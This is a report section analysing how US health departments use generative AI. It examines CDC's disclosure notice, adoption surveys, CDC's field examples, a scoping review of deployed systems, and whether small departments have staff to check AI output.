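CDC says in a short public notice that it sometimes uses generative AI to help create web pages, social media posts, fact sheets and graphics, and that "in every case" its experts review the material before use. Research, data and recommendations go through a separate agency review.

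CDC promises that the review happens "in an effort to ensure accuracy and quality", which commits it only to trying. It does not say what reviewers check, how long they have, or whether they open the sources. It also does not say whether the separate review of research has changed to deal with AI, for example by checking every reference against PubMed. That check would take little effort and would have caught the fake articles in the Kennedy report.

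CDC advises health departments to disclose when AI has contributed to public material. Its own blanket notice does not identify which pages AI contributed to, so a parent reading a CDC fact sheet on measles cannot tell from the notice whether AI helped write the fact sheet.

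## Surveys and reviews of AI use in health departments

Most of the people CDC wrote its guides for work outside the agency, in more than 3,300 local health departments and in state, tribal and territorial agencies. Surveys suggest that many of these departments now use AI, but estimates range from 5% to 83%, partly because the surveys took place at different times and measured different things.

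### Local departments

The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) surveyed local departments in January and February 2024. It invited a nationally representative random sample of 1,200, and 43% replied, or about 516. NACCHO's *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024) reports that 5% were using AI or machine learning, most often to write communication materials or plans. Among large departments, 24% were using AI or planned to within a year, compared with 7% of medium ones and 5% of small ones. (In NACCHO's *2024 Preparedness Profile Study Report*, small means serving fewer than 50,000 people and large means at least 500,000.)

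Those answers are nearly three years old. CDC still relied on them in its March 2026 guide to generative AI, where it wrote that drafting communications "is already the most common use" among local departments with AI tools. That claim is based on what about 26 departments (5 per cent of 516) were doing in early 2024.

A newer survey covers only Ohio, where the state's association of health commissioners sent 26 questions to all 111 local health districts in February 2026 and 54 (49%) replied. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports that 83% of those 54 knew of AI use among their staff. Districts that use AI may have been more likely to reply, but that can't explain the whole difference from 2024. The statewide share would still be 41% if none of the 57 districts that didn't reply used AI, and 92% if all of them did.

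"Known use" is also a broad category, since it includes a single nurse drafting emails with a free chatbot. NACCHO asked whether the department was using AI, and a director could have truthfully answered no even if a nurse was using a chatbot this way.

Rules have lagged behind AI use in Ohio. Only 28% of the districts had a written AI policy, 48% had no formal IT or legal approval for AI use, and a third could not name a clear decision-maker. Yet 93% did not permit staff to put sensitive data into AI tools, so at least 65% had that rule without a written AI policy. These districts may have relied on an older privacy policy or simply told staff, and in either case a new employee might not hear about the rule.

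Schott and Warner found wider gaps in smaller districts. About 35% of all responding districts had received formal AI training, but only 25% of those serving 50,000 people or fewer had. The smallest districts were also the least likely to have built AI into their work. General local government in Wisconsin shows a similar pattern, according to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026). The cities and villages whose leaders used AI at least occasionally averaged 7,403 residents, compared with 2,279 for the others.

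### State agencies and their staff

In its 2025 survey of member agencies, the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO) found that about two thirds were using AI (*The State of AI in Public Health*, 2026). The most common uses were administration and writing reports, at 30% each. Only six agencies (14%) used AI to detect anomalies, monitor disease or make predictions.

ASTHO reports 41 responding offices, but its percentages imply 44 answers to most questions. It also reports that 32% of agencies had enterprise AI tools, although its count of 16 agencies would be 36% of 44. These errors are too small to change the overall findings. A bigger problem is ASTHO's statement that these tools "can safely process electronic health records". Its published question was about what kind of AI software agencies use, so the answers do not show whether anyone tested the software with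 patient data.

Policies were more common among the state agencies, 64% of which had one, than among Ohio's local districts. Most of these were statewide policies, which may contain little about health. Only five agencies had written their own. In September, KFF (2026) called one Ohio health department's new policy a "rare example" of a health-specific one. Privacy and data security were the most common topics, covered in 81% of the state agencies' policies. Only 34% covered leadership and workforce readiness.

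A policy also has little effect if staff can't find it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action*, a 2024 survey of trainee field epidemiologists in the United States, Canada and Europe, reports that 47% of respondents knew their institution had AI guidelines and 42% were unsure. Of the 49 who knew, 33 knew where to find the guidelines, roughly a third of everyone who answered. Only 20% had received any AI training.

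The Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) emailed a survey to its members in July and August 2025 and received 393 replies, but does not give a response rate. Its report, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Public Health Laboratories* (2026), found that 55% of respondents never used AI at work and 47% did not know whether their leaders supported it. Some gave the extra time needed to check AI output as a reason not to use it. CDC does not list this time among the costs when it estimates the chatbot's savings.

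The four main surveys measured quite different things:

| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACCHO | January–February 2024 | About 516 local departments | The department uses AI or machine learning | 5% |
| ASTHO | 2025 | 41 state and territorial offices | The agency uses AI | About 67% |
| APHL | July–August 2025 | 393 laboratory staff and other members | The respondent uses AI at work at least occasionally | About 44% |
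| Schott and Warner | February 2026 | 54 Ohio districts | The district knows of some AI use | 83% |

In 2025, CDC ran its own survey of health departments that receive its Epidemiology and Laboratory Capacity grants. CDC writes in the guide that many agencies "that have adopted AI" already use generative AI in daily work to edit documents, summarise meetings, fix code, prepare communications and pilot chatbots. CDC gives no sample size, response rate or percentages. Without them, the finding is nearly circular, because almost any agency that had adopted AI by 2025 would have been using generative AI.

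ASTHO's survey supports Travis Hoppe's explanation that CDC wrote the guides because its partners wanted them. When ASTHO asked about obstacles, 64% of agencies named the lack of established guidance on AI in public health, the most common answer. Lack of skills came next at 55%, followed by worries about accuracy at 45%. Evaluation data on tested uses was wanted by 27%, but CDC has not published that data.

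### Agents and deep research in the surveys

None of these surveys has produced a figure for the use of agentic AI or deep research. NACCHO's survey came a year before OpenAI launched its deep research tool. ASTHO's survey offered "chatbots and conversational agents" as an answer, but "agents" there means programs that talk to people. An epidemiologist who ran deep research in ChatGPT would have counted as a user of "consumer generative AI tools", the same category as a colleague who used ChatGPT to shorten a memo.

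These surveys therefore don't show how many health departments CDC's guide to deep research affects, or whether the guide has changed what they do. NACCHO or ASTHO could fix this by asking in the next round whether staff have used a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes a cited report, and who checked the tool's last report.

### CDC's field examples

CDC's guide to generative AI also contains four short accounts from the field. The most detailed one is about a state health and human services department that had recorded more than 60 hours of meetings on modernising its data. Staff told CDC that generative AI took about 1.5 hours to summarise the transcripts and pick out common themes. They estimated that the same work would take seven hours per session by hand.

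It isn't clear whether the 1.5 hours also refers to one session. If it does, and each session lasted two hours, the department had about 30 sessions and saved 5.5 hours on each, or 165 hours in total. But staff still had to pull out key quotes, deal with poor audio and confirm the themes, and CDC does not say whether the 1.5 hours includes that work. If that work added two hours per session, the saving would fall to 105 hours. That would still be a good result, but it relies on an estimate of seven hours per session for work that nobody did.

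The example is at least a sensible use of the technology, because the people checking the summary had attended the meetings or could ask someone who had.

The other accounts have no figures for time or accuracy. Several agencies tried using AI to tidy documents and redact sensitive information, and CDC reports that they spent less time on routine review. For redaction, the number of names the software missed matters more than the time saved, since one missed name could expose a patient. Local departments used AI to draft health advice in plain language and in several languages. County human services offices used it to draft case summaries and prepare referrals. CDC took that example from a December 2024 publication by the National Association of Counties. None of the four accounts describes a deep research tool or an agent.

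Examples like these can show what is possible, but not what usually happens. Suppose 100 departments try AI on their meeting transcripts, and it saves time in 30, makes no difference in 50 and wastes time in 20. The 30 have a success to present at a CDC meeting, the 50 have nothing to report, and the 20 may prefer not to mention it. CDC then picks the clearest stories, because it wants examples that others can follow. It could fill the same page whether five departments had succeeded or 90.

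Self-reporting is a second problem, because a manager who argued for the pilot often also estimates how long the work would have taken without it. CDC fairly describes the examples as illustrations. But it also makes the broader claim that agencies "consistently report time savings", without saying how many agencies it asked or how many reported none.

### The October 2026 scoping review

Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, looked for published accounts of AI that public health bodies had actually used. A scoping review maps what research exists and does not usually try to calculate how well something works. The team, mostly from British universities, searched four databases for work published between January 2020 and 24 July 2025. Two reviewers screened 5,400 titles and abstracts, then read 155 papers in full. Only eight qualified:

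| System | Where | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, a chatbot for a nutrition programme | Texas | The 19 mothers interviewed found it more efficient than calling, emailing or visiting a clinic |
| S.A.R.A.H., the World Health Organization's (WHO) chatbot | Worldwide | Given ten false health claims, it sometimes changed the subject or offered no relevant evidence |
| CareCall, which phones socially isolated people | South Korea | The 21 agency workers interviewed reached more people but had more work |
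| Chloe, a COVID-19 chatbot | Canada | 82% accurate in English and 71% in French |
| HeHealth, an app that checks photographs for mpox | Singapore | Detected 90% of cases and correctly cleared 87% of people without mpox |
| Forecasts of winter demand for care | England | Predicted the peak in emergency visits for bronchiolitis, but not the peak in calls about coughs until more data came in |
| DAISY, which screens studies for reviews | Canada | Classified 98% of 21,729 citations correctly |
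| Three tools for removing duplicates and ranking studies | United Kingdom | Saved time, and put nearly all the relevant studies in the first third of the list |

The eight reports gave mixed evidence on effectiveness, and most did not test it rigorously. The researchers who tried S.A.R.A.H. called it a "potential threat to erode trust in the WHO itself". S.A.R.A.H., Chloe and HeHealth have since gone offline. The Texas chatbot was still running in January 2026.

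CareCall, a chatbot that phones people, is the most useful case for readers of CDC's field examples. It found needs that staff would otherwise have missed, as intended. But some people didn't want to talk to a machine and stopped answering, so workers had to phone them to make sure they were safe. Counting only the chatbot's calls would have shown a large saving but left out this extra work.

The uses in the last two rows of the table are the closest to deep research, but they are much safer. In Canada and the United Kingdom, people conducted the reviews and used software to sort studies from a systematic search, whereas a deep research tool runs the search, chooses the studies and writes the conclusion. DAISY's 98% may be less impressive than it looks, because if only 5% of the citations were relevant, a program that rejected them all would score 95%. Stronger evidence is that DAISY found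 relevant studies that the human reviewers had missed, about 3% of those included.

Harrison and colleagues limited the review to settings relevant to high-income countries and to papers in English. They excluded outbreaks because others had already studied AI in outbreaks extensively. This probably excluded TowerScout, CDC's best-documented system, although three of the eight reports concern COVID-19 or mpox. The search ended less than six months after OpenAI launched deep research, too soon for much about it to appear in journals. The search covered research databases but not health departments' websites, where a county would be more likely to describe a pilot.

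The authors accept that smaller teams may be using AI without publishing anything. All eight reports came from larger organisations, and only one came from the United States. People the authors consulted suggested that smaller organisations might adopt AI faster because they have less bureaucracy, but the Ohio results suggest the opposite.

Even with these limits, there is little evidence about what AI has done in public health practice. The team found eight reports on this, compared with 67 reports describing 44 potential uses in their companion review of what AI might do. They conclude that it is difficult to know "which uses of AI, if any, would be useful to adopt", and they ask health departments to evaluate new tools and publish the results.

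### "How, not if"

Many people who advise health departments regard the question of whether to use AI as settled. *AI use in public health should be a ‘how,’ not an ‘if’*, from the American Public Health Association's (APHA) Public Health Newswire, describes professionals who are exploring AI to streamline their work, with safeguards. *Public health leaders explore AI’s potential* (Meador, 2025) reports that Kais Gadhoumi of Duke University said at the association's 2025 meeting that AI could become an essential tool given the right guardrails. Schott and Warner use almost the same "how, not whether" wording about Ohio. JPHMP Direct's *Bringing AI to the Front Lines of Public Health* summarises a column that goes further, calling inaction the greater danger.

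Two physicians, Terry Adirim of the Uniformed Services University and Amy Molten of Tufts University, published an essay online in the *American Journal of Public Health* on 9 September 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, they argue that health systems cannot responsibly adopt industry-driven AI in its current state. They write that agencies are deploying many tools under fragmented rules and standards, and that vendors and agencies often play down the risk of false health information.

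In an essay, Adirim and Molten call for assessments of how AI tools affect disadvantaged groups, continuous monitoring for bias, validation in the local community and human oversight of major decisions. They also want national standards on transparency and testing, according to APHA's *AJPH Highlights the Need for Stronger Governance for Ethical Implementation* (2026). The essay is an argument, not a new study. Many of its examples involve tools that deal with the public or use personal data, such as symptom chatbots and location tracking. Using AI to search literature raises fewer of those concerns, but it can also produce outdated or false information.

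The two camps agree that AI needs safeguards but disagree about whether a department can start before they exist. "How, not if" is a reasonable answer for AI as a whole, because staff already use it and a ban would mostly lead them to hide it. It is a poor answer for a particular tool, because a health department can accept that AI will remain in use and still decide that it should not use deep research to compare state laws.

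Some advisers also overstate what the tools can do. In an interview that ASTHO (2026) broadcast on 30 June, Tatiana Lin of the Kansas Health Institute said that literature scans no longer have to stop at a few articles and can take in "all the literature". But in the test by Liu and colleagues, the best of three chatbots found 63% of the studies that experts had included. Lin also stressed responsible use and human expertise, but a department that believed her remark about literature would have little reason to look for studies the tool missed. CDC recommends the institute's policy template, and the institute says its joint training programme has reached about 9,000 people.

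### Can a small department follow the advice?

Some county health departments are very small, and their conditions look quite different from CDC's. In *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, an informatics specialist at a state agency describes some of them as roughly "half an FTE of a public health nurse", meaning half of one full-time post.

CDC suggests products that have federal security authorisation or are available through HHS or state purchasing. Most Ohio districts that have adopted AI use free tools, which Schott and Warner warn may carry extra security risks. Choosing a paid tool is also difficult because, as Lin told ASTHO, there are thousands of products and IT departments are still learning how to assess them.

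**Policy and legal advice.** A half-time nurse is unlikely to write an AI policy from scratch, but she may be able to use a template. The Kansas Health Institute is preparing templates for Colorado's local departments, including rural ones with one or two staff, and Ohio's association is drafting its own around state law. A template can include a rule against uploading patient records, but it can't resolve legal questions such as whether Idaho's medical freedom law overrides the state's school boards.

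The hardest condition to meet is having an expert to check the output. More than 60% of the local departments in NACCHO's survey had no staff dedicated to informatics, and only a third had epidemiologists doing informatics work. The measles comparison needed both an epidemiologist and a lawyer.

The de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) surveyed state and local public health workers in March 2026 and received 4,827 replies, a 36% response rate. Compared with 2024, 41% said their unit's budget was worse and 35% said their burnout was worse. One in four planned to leave within a year. The survey did not cover AI, but a department that loses a quarter of its staff also loses people who could have spotted errors in AI output.

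CDC's guide lists a lack of capacity for human review as one of the signs against adopting generative AI, so many small departments are not ready by CDC's criteria. The guide includes no advice on what they should do instead.

Other organisations can supply some of what is missing. Ohio's association has run three training sessions with more than 450 attendees and plans to let staff in every district try paid AI tools. These measures cover policy, training and access, but none of the five projects that Schott and Warner list provides people to check the output. The pilot could therefore give small districts better tools before they have enough staff to review what the tools produce.

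Health districts could also share the work of checking. If all 111 Ohio districts ran the same measles comparison and each spent two hours checking 40 citations, the checking would take 222 hours in total. Instead, a lawyer and an epidemiologist at the state association could check one version properly and send it to everyone. This works for questions that many counties have in common, but not for a problem in only one, such as an unusual chemical spill.

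Small departments arguably still have the most to gain. The half-time nurse would never have compared six states' laws by hand, so without the flawed draft she would have none. If she uses it to work out what to ask the state health department's lawyers, an error wastes a few minutes of a phone call. But if she copies it into a letter to parents because she has nobody to ask, any error reaches them without the check that CDC's advice relies on.
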